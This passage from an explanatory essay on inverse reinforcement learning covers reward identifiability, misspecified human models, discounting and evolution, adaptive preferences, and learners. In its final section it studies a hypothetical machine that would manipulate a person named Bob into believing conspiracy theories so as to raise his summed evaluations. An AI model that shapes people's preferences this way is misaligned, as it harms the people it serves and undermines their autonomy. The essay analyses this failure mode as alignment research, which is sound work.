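The false values of 25 and −80 fit the behaviour, but few people would believe them. Suppose the observer knows the value of the paths and starts with the same normal prior, centred on zero, for the value of a coffee and the value of a closed door. The behaviour shows that these average 4, so the most probable values are 4.7 and 1.2. When the café is open 79% of the time, these values imply an average of 3.96, almost exactly the true 3.95. When it is open only 20% of the time, they imply 1.88 instead of the true 1. This error is larger, but the observer still correctly favours the park. In this example, the observer's error grows with the size of the change in the environment.

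The theorems are compatible with this because they concern guarantees. Skalse and Abate show that a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behaviour can at best halve the largest possible error. When two candidates are a distance of 1 apart, any answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them. But a good rule can make large errors rare. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being in a plausible set, and the observer always picks from that set when possible, a guarantee that holds within the set will hold 95% of the time.

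Many researchers assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. Redistribution is then impossible, and the proof for wrong transition functions no longer applies. Skalse and Abate nevertheless think the overall conclusion changes little. In the café example, the false values can be assigned to actions taken one step later, with 25 for buying a coffee at the open café and −80 for turning back from a closed door. These rewards depend only on the state and action and are just as hard to tell from the true ones.

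For a Boltzmann observer who considers only a restricted set of reward functions, a wrong transition function gives the right ranking only if some wrong value of β would have produced the same behaviour. A wrong discount factor can sometimes meet this condition. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.8 and the observer thinks it is 0.9. If the observer knows that all reward comes one step after setting off, the error multiplies every Q-value by the same number. This is equivalent to a wrong β, so the ranking is still right.

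Another of their results is less serious than it looks. If small changes in reward always produce small changes in behaviour, then some tiny change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward function by the maximum distance of 1. The proof uses people who are nearly indifferent between their options. For example, someone who goes to the café 51% of the time slightly prefers it to the park. If the observer estimates 49%, the inferred ranking is reversed, so the distance is 1. But with β = 1 the difference in value is only 0.04, so the person would lose very little if an assistant always chose the park. The distance doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward function to the same length. Excluding small rewards doesn't avoid the theorem, because shaping can make rewards large without making the person care more about their choices.

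### When errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, present both a warning and a more hopeful result. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the values of coffee and walks. The observer picks the parameters that make the record most probable under the assumed model, and the error is the squared distance between these and the true ones. To measure how wrong the behavioural model is, Hong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

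D = Σ π*(a | s) log [π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)],

where π* is the person's policy and π̃ is the policy that the observer's model predicts. D is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the inferred reward can be wrong by more than half the largest possible error, however small the divergence allowed between the assumed model and the rule the person actually follows. This is possible for any assumed model and any record of behaviour, even when the person's rule stays within the allowed divergence in every state and for every reward function, and makes the recorded actions the most likely ones.

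Hong and colleagues' construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. If a driver once turned the wheel by 3.27 degrees, the construction puts a very narrow spike in the driver's probabilities at that angle. The spike contains almost no probability, so the divergence stays tiny. But every recorded action lies on such a spike, so the spikes determine what the observer infers. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the driver's bias would have to match the record exactly, and the driver would have to favour 3.27 degrees while hardly ever choosing 3.28.

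The hopeful result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some positive amount λ. Under this condition, for both the true and the assumed policy,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/λ) E[D],

where θ̃ is the inferred list of parameters and θ* the true one. The average on the left is over possible records, and the one on the right is over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

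Suppose the café is worth 0.9 more to the person than the park. A model with β = 1 predicts that they will choose the café 71% of the time, but out of habit they choose it 73% of the time. The divergence is 0.0009. If the observer knows that the difference in value is between −2 and 2, then λ is about 0.1, and the limit on the error is about 0.13. With plenty of data, the observer will infer a difference of 0.99, which is too high by 0.09.

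Hong and colleagues explain that the condition fails if, as a reward rises, an action becomes less likely and then more likely again. They consider this unusual, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But a student may skip revision if they care little about an exam, revise if they care moderately, and be too anxious to start if they care a great deal. If the student doesn't revise, the observer can't tell whether they care very little or very much, and a small error in the model could switch the inference from one to the other.

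Hong and colleagues also applied the bound to people with false beliefs about the dynamics and to people who discount the future too heavily. They tested the theory in grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft. Small errors in the behavioural model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either with various simulated biases or with a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. These tests support the claim that ordinary biases are less damaging than the constructed ones, but they cover only a few simple tasks.

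### Why the results don't conflict

The guarantee from Hong and colleagues assumes that a single set of parameter values fits the behaviour best. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong, and make it to study misspecification separately from partial identifiability. Skalse and Abate object that it rarely holds in practice, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

In the café example, the assumption fails if the observer knows neither the value of the coffee nor the value of the paths. Raising the first by 1.25 and the second by 1 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the curve is flat in that direction, no positive λ exists, and the bound doesn't apply. If the observer already knows the value of the paths, only the value of the coffee is unknown, and the bound can apply. A better behavioural model is therefore guaranteed to improve the inference only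 if other information rules out the rewards that behaviour can't distinguish.

The two groups also measure different things. Hong and colleagues would count the confusion between visiting the café 51% and 49% of the time as a tiny error, since the inferred values are off by only 0.08, but under STARC it is the largest error possible. Hong and colleagues also average the model's accuracy over records for the person's true reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function.

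Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward parameters, but choose not to bound how badly a machine could perform if it used the inferred reward in an unknown environment. They note that some environments would greatly amplify even a small difference between the inferred and true rewards.

### What route planning shows

IRL has nevertheless worked on a very large scale. The Google Maps project by Barnes and colleagues (2024), mentioned earlier, improved recommended routes and is the largest published real-world application Rawat and Rust know of.

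This is good evidence that IRL can produce useful recommendations under favourable conditions. A route planner mainly needs to find the best route, so it can meet the weaker of Skalse and Abate's two standards. Maps supply much of the environment model, and most recommendations concern roads like those in the data. A false reward function that would fail only under very different dynamics may therefore do no harm. The behavioural model can also be wrong about many of the travellers' mistakes, as long as the travellers usually make the best choice.

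Better routes are weaker evidence that the model has correctly inferred what travellers value. Suppose drivers avoid a street that is both congested and badly lit. A model that attributes this entirely to congestion and one that attributes it entirely to safety will recommend the same detour. If a new bypass removes the traffic but the street stays dark, the first model will send drivers down the street and the second won't. Data from many cities can help to separate the two explanations, because some congested streets are well lit. But the app's model has more than three parameters for every trip. Each trip provides many observations because it involves many turns, but the data may still leave many parameters poorly determined. If some of the travellers were following the app's directions, their trips would also support its existing estimates, even where they would have preferred another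 road.

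## Does knowing how preferences evolved help to identify them?

Behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and errors, so an observer needs other information to choose among them. Knowing how humans evolved might help. A disposition that looks irrational in a modern city may have been sensible in the ancestral environments where it evolved. An observer who understood those environments could attribute some of today's odd choices to changed surroundings, instead of inventing an odd preference to explain each one.

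Economists usually take preferences as given, but Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, urged them to study where preferences come from. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, summarises three decades of models in which individuals inherit preferences that determine their behaviour, and their behaviour determines their evolutionary success. The lecture slides *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) compare natural selection to an employer who can choose what an employee wants but can't make the employee's decisions. The employer cares only about fitness, roughly the number of descendants.

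A related idea is resource rationality, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed. It asks what someone with limited time and attention should choose, taking into account the effort of thinking. Suppose that comparing phone contracts would save a person $2 on average, but they would pay $3 to avoid the effort. They do best to keep their old contract. An observer who ignores the effort will conclude that they prefer the old contract itself.

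Armstrong and Mindermann describe the possibility that many apparent biases are the best use of limited thinking in some range of ancestral environments. If this turned out to be true, the observer would have the prior over planners that behaviour can't supply.

### Impatience or expected loss

Discounting is the best-developed example. The hyperbolic formula multiplies the value of a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt), where k seems to measure impatience. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou derived the same formula for someone who isn't impatient at all but thinks the reward might be lost before it arrives.

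Suppose an animal stores food and a rival may steal it. If the chance of theft per day is a constant λ, called the hazard rate, the food survives t days with probability e^(−λt). An animal that knows λ should discount exponentially at that rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) compares this to a lender, who should charge interest that matches the risk of default.

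In Sozou's model the hazard is constant but unknown. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, write out the belief that produces the formula, an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the chance of survival over every possible hazard gives

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. With a known hazard of 0.05 a day, a reward has a 22% chance of lasting 30 days and a 0.7% chance of lasting 100. If 0.05 is only the average of the possible hazards, the chances are 40% and 17%. They are higher because some of the possible hazards are very low, and rewards last a long time under those. Fedus and colleagues note that other beliefs about the hazard lead to other discount curves.

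The same choices can therefore express impatience or a belief about danger. Suppose two people both choose $100 now over $150 in 30 days. One is impatient, with k = 0.05, and the other is patient but expects a 60% chance that the $150 will never arrive. Both value the delayed payment at $60. Guaranteeing the payment would raise that value to $150 for the patient person but wouldn't change it for the impatient one. A locked savings account might help the impatient person if they want to save, but would expose the patient person to the loss they fear. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) warn of a related confusion, in which doubts about whether a payment will arrive make the effective discount rate fall as the wait gets longer, even though the person's underlying impatience doesn't fall.

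Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tried to separate doubt from impatience by asking people about their doubts. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to make imaginary choices between a smaller amount now and 1,000 yen after a delay of between a week and 25 years. The students then estimated how likely they were to receive the delayed money. Their estimates followed Sozou's curve more closely than an exponential one, and students whose estimates fell faster as the delay grew also tended to discount more, with a correlation of 0.47.

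But doubt didn't seem to explain all the discounting. Takahashi and colleagues also measured how heavily each student marked down a delayed reward for a given amount of doubt, and this didn't correlate significantly with the student's overall discounting. With so few students, that is weak evidence. The students also typically put the chance of receiving money after a year at about 60%, yet the median discount rate implies that they valued it at about 85% of the same amount now. Perhaps they ignored their doubts when choosing because the money was imaginary. Whatever the reason, an observer can't assume that people choose according to the beliefs they state.

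Takahashi and colleagues suggest a third explanation. Suppose the person knows the hazard rate λ but perceives long delays as compressed, so that a delay of D feels like α log(1 + βD), where α and β describe their sense of time. The reward's perceived chance of surviving is then 1/(1 + βD)^(λα), which is also a hyperbola. An observer with only the discount curve can't tell whether it reflects impatience, fear of loss or a distorted sense of time.

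### Changing one's mind

Following one offer over time provides more information than a series of new offers. Collins says in *Evolution and irrationality* that people stick to their plans in most evolutionary models of time preference, and presents Sozou's model as a possible explanation of why real people don't. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model predicts the opposite when the person is waiting for a particular reward.

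In the earlier choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, with k = 1, the person at first plans to wait for the $110. If 30 days pass and neither offer has fallen through, the person should expect a lower hazard, because a high one would probably have destroyed the offers by now. The updating rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) reduces the expected hazard from 1 a day to 1/31 a day. The chance that the $110 survives one more day is 31/32, so the offer is now worth $106.56, and the person still waits. An impatient hyperbolic discounter would now take the $100. A change of mind is therefore evidence against Sozou's explanation. Sticking to the plan doesn't prove that the person fears a loss, since an impatient person who discounts exponentially would also stick to it.

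Dasgupta and Maskin propose a different evolutionary explanation for changes of mind, based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries are worth 1 and should ripen in 10 days, and the blackberries are worth 1.35 and should ripen in 20. Each crop has a 4% chance of ripening early on each day before then, and crows may eat the fruit at a hazard of 0.1 a day. At the start, waiting for the blackberries is worth 0.50 and waiting for the raspberries 0.47. After eight days in which nothing has ripened, the blackberries are worth 0.67 and the raspberries 0.83. The bird is now right to switch to the raspberries, because much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance is shrinking.

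Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the bird can judge the size of a reward and when it is due, but not the chance that it will come early. Evolution therefore gives the bird an urge that suits the average case but not unusual ones. They apply this to experiments in which pigeons chose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later, neither of which could come early. Many pigeons that chose the larger amount switched to the smaller one when it was nearly due. The pigeons could also peck a key that prevented them from switching. Few did so in the early rounds, but many of those that had often switched eventually learned to use it. People do something similar when they save for Christmas in an account they can't draw on early.

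The evolutionary proposal requires results like this one, which predicts both where an urge is useful and where it is a mistake. But the prediction depends on the typical ancestral environment. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, if only the sooner reward might come early, it could become less attractive as time passed instead. They acknowledge that a proper test would examine the decisions each species typically faces.

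Other features of the environment could explain impatience. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives the rule that a person should wait for as long as the reward grows at a faster percentage rate than they discount it. Choices depend only on the difference between these two rates, so slower growth has the same effect on choices as faster discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt also note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals.

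Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that unpredictable rewards and the danger of falling below subsistence account for some of the gap. In their model, unpredictability lowers a reward's effective growth rate by ½ρσ², where σ measures how much the reward fluctuates and ρ how strongly the person avoids risk. If σ is 0.1 a year and ρ is 2 for a rich person, the loss is one percentage point a year. For someone with only 10% more than they need to survive, ρ rises to 22 and the loss to 11 points, even though the two people have the same utility function and discount rate. An observer who ignored this difference would conclude that the poorer person was much more impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend experiments that vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the hazards. For people whose impatience comes from real hazards or poor returns, they suggest measures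 such as insurance and access to credit.

### The taste for sugar

A more basic objection is that evolution selected for reproduction, while people value other things. If the observer treats natural selection as the decision-maker and infers its goal from human dispositions, the inferred goal will be fitness. This may be correct for natural selection but wrong for every individual person.

The table compares three reward functions that could explain a taste for sugar.

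| What the person might value | Ripe or unripe fruit | Diet drink or milk | Using contraception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Ripe fruit | Diet drink | Indifferent |
| Calories | Ripe fruit | Milk | Indifferent |
| Having descendants | Ripe fruit | Milk | Opposed |

If sweet food was almost always nourishing in the ancestral environment, choices between ripe and unripe fruit can't show whether a person values sweetness, nourishment or having descendants. Modern choices are more informative, because someone who chooses a diet drink, and uses contraception because they don't want children, shows that they care about more than calories and descendants. Under the evolutionary proposal, both choices would count as misfires, but they are better evidence of what the person values than their ancestors' choices of fruit.

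Evolutionary psychologists distinguish between executing an adaptation, which means acting on an evolved disposition, and pursuing fitness as a goal. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) examines why natural selection might produce motives that seem dysfunctional. One example is that moths fly towards light, presumably because they can't work out the benefits of meeting the other moths that gather there. A moth circling a porch lamp is executing this adaptation whether or not other moths are present.

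Samuelson and Swinkels also describe Robson's explanation of why people care about things like food for their own sake. Someone who cared only about descendants would have very little evidence about which foods were good for them, because nobody has enough children to learn from, whereas someone who enjoys certain nutrients gets feedback at every meal.

### Why Armstrong and Mindermann reject the proposal

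Armstrong and Mindermann reject using ancestral environments to identify human preferences. They argue that it seems extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

A possible reply to the second reason comes from the economic models, in which people can want things other than fitness. An observer could use such a model to predict which wants natural selection would have favoured, without assuming that anybody wants as many descendants as possible. But this makes the first problem harder. The observer would need to know what ancestral environments were like, what people could find out about them and how much effort thinking took, and then work out which combination of wants and abilities left the most descendants.

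Even perfect knowledge of the past wouldn't let us separate preferences from errors, because natural selection acts on what organisms do. An ancestor who likes sugar and chooses well would eat the same food, and leave as many descendants, as one who hates sugar but always chooses the opposite of what they want. Natural selection would favour neither unless one of their brains took more energy to run. The reversed explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore fit evolutionary history as well as they fit present behaviour.

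An evolved preference may also have more than one part. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) starts from the finding that people choose according to "decision utilities", which routinely overestimate how good the results will feel. Its model gives a possible reason. It can be useful for people's enjoyment to adjust to past experience, but anticipating those adjustments can distort their choices over time. Separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people experience reduces this problem. Suppose a person works for a promotion as if it were worth 10 to them, then enjoys it as if it were worth 4. Their choices reveal the 10. The model can explain why the numbers differ, but an assistant deciding whether to encourage the person to seek another promotion still has to choose which one to use.

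### Values learned within a lifetime

Evolution may have shaped how people acquire values more than the values themselves. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) points out that organisms can't directly maximise their own fitness because they can't observe it. Natural selection instead favours organisms that find certain things rewarding, such as food or freedom from pain. During a person's life, their brain learns which situations lead to these rewards, groups similar situations into concepts and attaches good or bad feelings to those concepts. Sotala suggests that these concepts are the person's values. A value can outlast the reward it came from, so someone who came to love cooking because their family praised it may still love it when they live alone.

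Sotala cites simulations by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing to increase their fitness during the first half of their lives. The most successful agents had a reward function that made them use this "childhood" to practise simple skills they would need later. Children may similarly enjoy play for its own sake, even if play evolved because it prepares them for adult life. An observer who inferred only why play evolved would miss this enjoyment.

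Sotala argues that a machine should first find out what a particular person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and the feelings attached to them. Choices alone can be poor evidence of these concepts and feelings. In a test of self-control, children point to one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. An observer who assumes that they choose rationally will infer that they want fewer treats.

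Sotala says that the account isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain inner conflict. It also gives liking something priority over wanting it, a normative assumption that Sotala calls a preliminary conjecture. Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and a person can do one without the other.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggests that people may be a tool of evolution rather than what it optimises for, and mentions overeating as an example of how poorly they can fit their present environment. Human groups had to cooperate to survive, and Hadfield-Menell argues that this led parents to teach their children which behaviour is acceptable. A machine might learn values in a similar way, from a guardian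 and from the communities around it.

Sotala and Hadfield-Menell both allow that people with similar genes can have very different values. Sotala describes children in Orissa, India, who grow up with rules about how pure a person must be to enter each part of a temple, and who may come to see ideas of sacredness as self-evident. Knowing about the children's distant ancestors might explain why they could learn these rules, but not what the rules were.

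### Using evolution as a prior

Evolutionary explanations can still help an observer decide which biases to expect. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to choose small immediate rewards even when waiting would bring them more food overall. This makes it more plausible that people have similar urges.

Suppose that someone starts saving for Christmas in January but spends the money on a holiday in August. An observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to care more about Christmas or more about the holiday. Someone who cares more about the holiday would spend the money with probability 80%. Someone who cares more about Christmas would spend it with probability 80% if they have strong short-term urges, and 5% if they don't. If the observer thinks that 5% of people have such urges, the odds after seeing the spending are about 9 to 1 that the person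 cares more about the holiday. If evidence from evolution and other animals raises the observer's estimate to 50%, those odds fall to about 2 to 1.

The better prior makes the observer less likely to mistake an urge for a considered preference. If the person had put the money in a locked account in January, that would be some evidence that they saw the urge to spend it as a mistake. But the observer would have to assume that the January plan counts for more than the August wish, and the origin of the urge doesn't justify that assumption. Two people may inherit the same taste for sugar, with the same evolutionary explanation, yet one may enjoy dessert every evening while the other would pay to be rid of the craving.

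## What if circumstances shape the preferences, or the person is still learning?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the person's preferences stay the same while the observer watches. But circumstances can change what people want, and this can look exactly like a change in what they can get.

Suppose Rosa, an accountant, has stopped applying for promotion at a firm that has never promoted a woman. The firm may be limiting only her options, so that she still wants a promotion but thinks applying is a waste of time. It may have changed what she wants, so that she no longer cares about promotion. Or it may have changed only how her wish shows in her behaviour, for example by waiting for employees to request a form when it used to ask each of them every year whether they wanted to apply.

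If Rosa values a promotion at 10 and the effort of applying at −1, but puts her chances at 2%, applying is worth 0.02 × 10 − 1 = −0.8, and with β = 1 she applies in 31% of years. If she no longer cares about promotion, applying is worth −1 and she applies in 27% of years. One career is too short to tell these rates apart. If the firm reforms and she now puts her chances at 50%, she applies in 98% of years when she wants promotion and still 27% when she doesn't. If the missing form was the problem, bringing back the yearly question would be enough to make her apply.

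The reform is a good test only if it doesn't also change what Rosa wants. Her wish might have faded while promotion was impossible and returned when it became possible, in which case she would apply just like someone who had wanted it all along. *Three analyses of sour grapes* compares three models of such changes and discusses the general difficulty of relating decisions people make in different situations.

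### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives the best-known account of wants that adjust to what is possible. It starts from La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

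If someone lowers the grapes and the fox still walks past, an observer with a perfect model will conclude, perhaps correctly, that he doesn't want them. Elster objects to the further conclusion that the fox is no worse off without them.

Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as a Buddhist might. The preface to the 2016 edition attributes the fox's change of heart to a blind drive operating "behind his back", in Elster's phrase. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting the unattainable as only one form of adaptation. The fox and the Buddhist both walk past the grapes, so an observer would need to know how each lost the desire before treating them differently.

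The preface also raises a problem for anyone who aims only to satisfy preferences. If people can adapt to anything, every policy will eventually satisfy them, so the aim gives no guidance on which policy to choose. An assistant told to keep Rosa satisfied could help her get promoted or wait until she no longer minded being passed over.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that measures of satisfaction can hide deprivation, because deprived people often adjust their wants to their situation. He proposed judging how people are doing by their capabilities, or what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, though people remain free not to use them. On this view, Rosa's lack of interest in promotion is no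 evidence that the firm treats her acceptably. She should have a real chance of promotion, which she can turn down.

Critics think this view is too quick to overrule people. In a much-discussed case, village women put up with bad conditions without complaint until they took part in an educational programme, after which they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Some critics think the women had always preferred clean water but had lacked information about what they could get, so the programme did not correct deformed preferences. An observer who agreed would explain Rosa's behaviour by her beliefs about her chances, and infer that she still wants a promotion.

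Other critics accept that wants can adapt but argue that an adapted want is the person's own if they endorse it on reflection. On this view, if Rosa thinks about how the firm has affected her and is still glad to have stopped competing, the observer should infer that she doesn't want a promotion and act on that. It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can endorse muddled preferences after a little thought, but requiring them to know everything relevant would rule out almost everyone's preferences.

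### Choices that depend on how someone asks

People may choose differently when a form has a different option already ticked, describes the same options as gains instead of losses, or mentions an irrelevant number. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to draw conclusions about a person's welfare from such choices without first deciding which of them show what the person really wants.

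They describe each choice by a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of the options. They call x unambiguously better than y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

Suppose Rosa can pay 0%, 5% or 20% of her salary into a pension. One version of the form describes the pay she would lose now, and the other describes the income she would gain later.

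| Options on the form | Her choice when the form describes lost pay | Her choice when it describes later income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 5% or 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 0% or 20% | 0% | 20% |
| All three | 0% | 5% |

She never chooses 20% when 5% is available, so 5% P\* 20%. The rule doesn't rank 0% against either of the others, because those choices depend on the wording. An adviser who followed the rule could justify moving her from 20% to 5%, but not between 0% and 5%.

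An observer who saw only the first version of the form would conclude that she didn't want to save. An observer who saw both versions equally often and ignored the wording would find that she chose 0% and 5% equally often, and conclude that she valued them equally. But if she did, a small bonus for choosing 5% would lead her to choose it on either form, whereas the wording may still influence her more than the bonus does.

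The rule cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c and c above a. It would then forbid every choice from the set of all three, because something better would always be available. But people do choose something from such a set, so the circle is impossible. The argument requires the observer to know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Bernheim and Rangel show that circles can occur if the observer knows only the choices from pairs.

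They also prove that among all rules that never count a person's own choice as a mistake, this one ranks the most options. If the person chooses consistently within each frame, and every set of options can appear in every frame, the rule ranks x above y exactly when the person prefers x to y in every frame. As the effect of framing shrinks, the rule's conclusions approach those of ordinary revealed preference.

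Someone has to decide which features count as ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so its colour is a feature of the option. When the person chooses and what number they have just heard are ancillary, because they are features of the act of choosing. Defaults can be harder to classify, because Rosa may read the pre-ticked option as her employer's advice, which is information about the options.

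The rule can also leave a lot undecided. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper prefers strawberry jam to any one other flavour, and to buying nothing, but buys nothing when the shop offers thirty flavours. Either buying strawberry jam or buying nothing could be best for this shopper. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices that seem confused or manipulated, and ask the analyst to justify doing so, but discarding choices is another normative assumption.

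Noise is a bigger problem for IRL. The rule depends on what a person never chooses, but a Boltzmann-rational person occasionally chooses every option. If Rosa ticked 20% by mistake on one form in a hundred, an observer who saw a hundred forms offering 5% and 20% would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake, which would remove the rule's only ranking. A more tolerant version could require only that she choose 5% more often than 20% in every frame, but it would need a model of errors, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids.

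### Learning from someone who is learning

People also change their behaviour because they find things out. Someone new to a city may try several cafés before settling on one. An observer who treats the early visits as considered choices will misread that person's preferences.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert if the observer knows how the learner learns. In their simplest example, action A usually produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the results are switched. An expert who knows the odds cares less about which action to take as ε approaches one half, and at one half their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer.

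A learner who starts with no opinion about either action reacts to the fruit they get. Suppose they take A, receive an apple and use that result as their estimate of A's value. With β = 1, they repeat A 73% of the time if they like apples and 27% if they prefer bananas, so one repetition favours "likes apples" by 2.7 to 1, whatever ε is. A single choice of A by an expert is more informative if ε is 0.1, favouring "likes apples" by 5 to 1, but if ε is 0.4, even two such choices favour it by only 2.2 to 1.

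Watching someone learn can even distinguish rewards that potential shaping makes indistinguishable in an expert's behaviour. Giles and Chan simulated people with one of four such reward functions. After watching a learner with β = 5 make 500 attempts, the observer was almost certain which function was the true one, while an expert's behaviour gave no information about this. The learner starts with all estimates at zero and adjusts them towards the rewards they receive, so the order in which their habits change depends on those rewards.

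This extra information depends heavily on the observer's model of the person. In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, the observer initially gave each a probability of 4%. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, the probability of the true reward function barely rose above that after 181 attempts. Recognising that the person was learning, but being wrong about exactly how, did much less harm. In one set of tests, the observer misjudged how the learner assigned credit for delayed rewards and still usually gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Giles and Chan also point out that mistaking a learner for an expert does the most harm early on, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

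These results come from simulations with specific learning rules. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell, asks what an observer can guarantee under weaker assumptions. One is that the person has "no regret". For a repeated choice among the same actions, this means that

max Σ R(a) − Σ R(a_t) ≤ f(T), with f(T)/T → 0,

where a_t is the action at time t, both sums run over T occasions and the maximum is over all fixed actions a. In other words, the average amount the person loses by not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero.

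The observer can then do well simply by guessing that the best action is whatever the person did last time. The observer repeats each of the person's mistakes one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 + f(T). When there are several states, the observer remembers the last action in each, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

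But the observer can't learn how strongly the person prefers the best action, as with someone who never makes mistakes. A person who always goes to the same café has no regret whether that café is better than the others or just as good. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so no method can infer rewards close to the truth in both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total error in the inferred rewards can therefore grow in proportion to the time spent watching.

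They get a stronger result for a person who makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the true rewards. Such a person's mistakes show how much worse the other options are. The observer counts how often the person has taken each action, p(a), and infers

R(a) = (1/β) [log p(a) − average of log p over all actions] + constant.

Suppose a newcomer visits the café and the park equally often for 20 Saturdays, then chooses the café 71% of the time. The café is worth 0.9 more to them than the park. Using the expected number of visits to each, the formula gives a difference of 0.70 after 100 Saturdays and 0.88 after 1,000, because the early exploration makes up a smaller share of the visits over time. The observer must know β and, to fix the constant, the sum of all the rewards. The bound also becomes weak if the person rarely takes one of the actions.

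Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some method can predict the Boltzmann policy for the true rewards with a total error that grows only with the square root of time. They make one conjecture for repeated choices and another for environments with several states. These bounds would not depend on how often the person takes their rarest action, and would also imply a guarantee about finding the best action.

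### When the preferences themselves change

The newcomer was learning about preferences they already had. If their tastes change instead, there may be no single set of preferences to converge on. An observer who combines records from before and after the change may infer preferences the person never had, as with the person who came to enjoy the park more in spring.

Tracking the change would solve the prediction problem, but a machine that acts for the person must also determine which preferences to serve, and its actions may influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to study this. It adds a cognitive state θ to the ordinary state s. θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the machine's actions can change both s and θ.

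In one example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and evaluates the first exposure at −100. But the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who evaluates each further exposure at +100. A machine that adds up Bob's evaluations as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since the total of −100 + 100 + 100 is higher than the total from leaving him alone.

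In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that serves his present ambition will push him into a life that he then rates −10 at every step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the machine.

| Which evaluations count | How the objective can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It rewards converting Bob |
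| The person's at the end | Bob's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in early views, and it pushes Derek into poetry |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine can't help them develop better preferences, and it still pushes Derek |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | It may permit little except doing nothing |
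| The person's now, for the next step only | It can reward clickbait that people soon regret |
| Those of one chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it may still change the person |
| Those of every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

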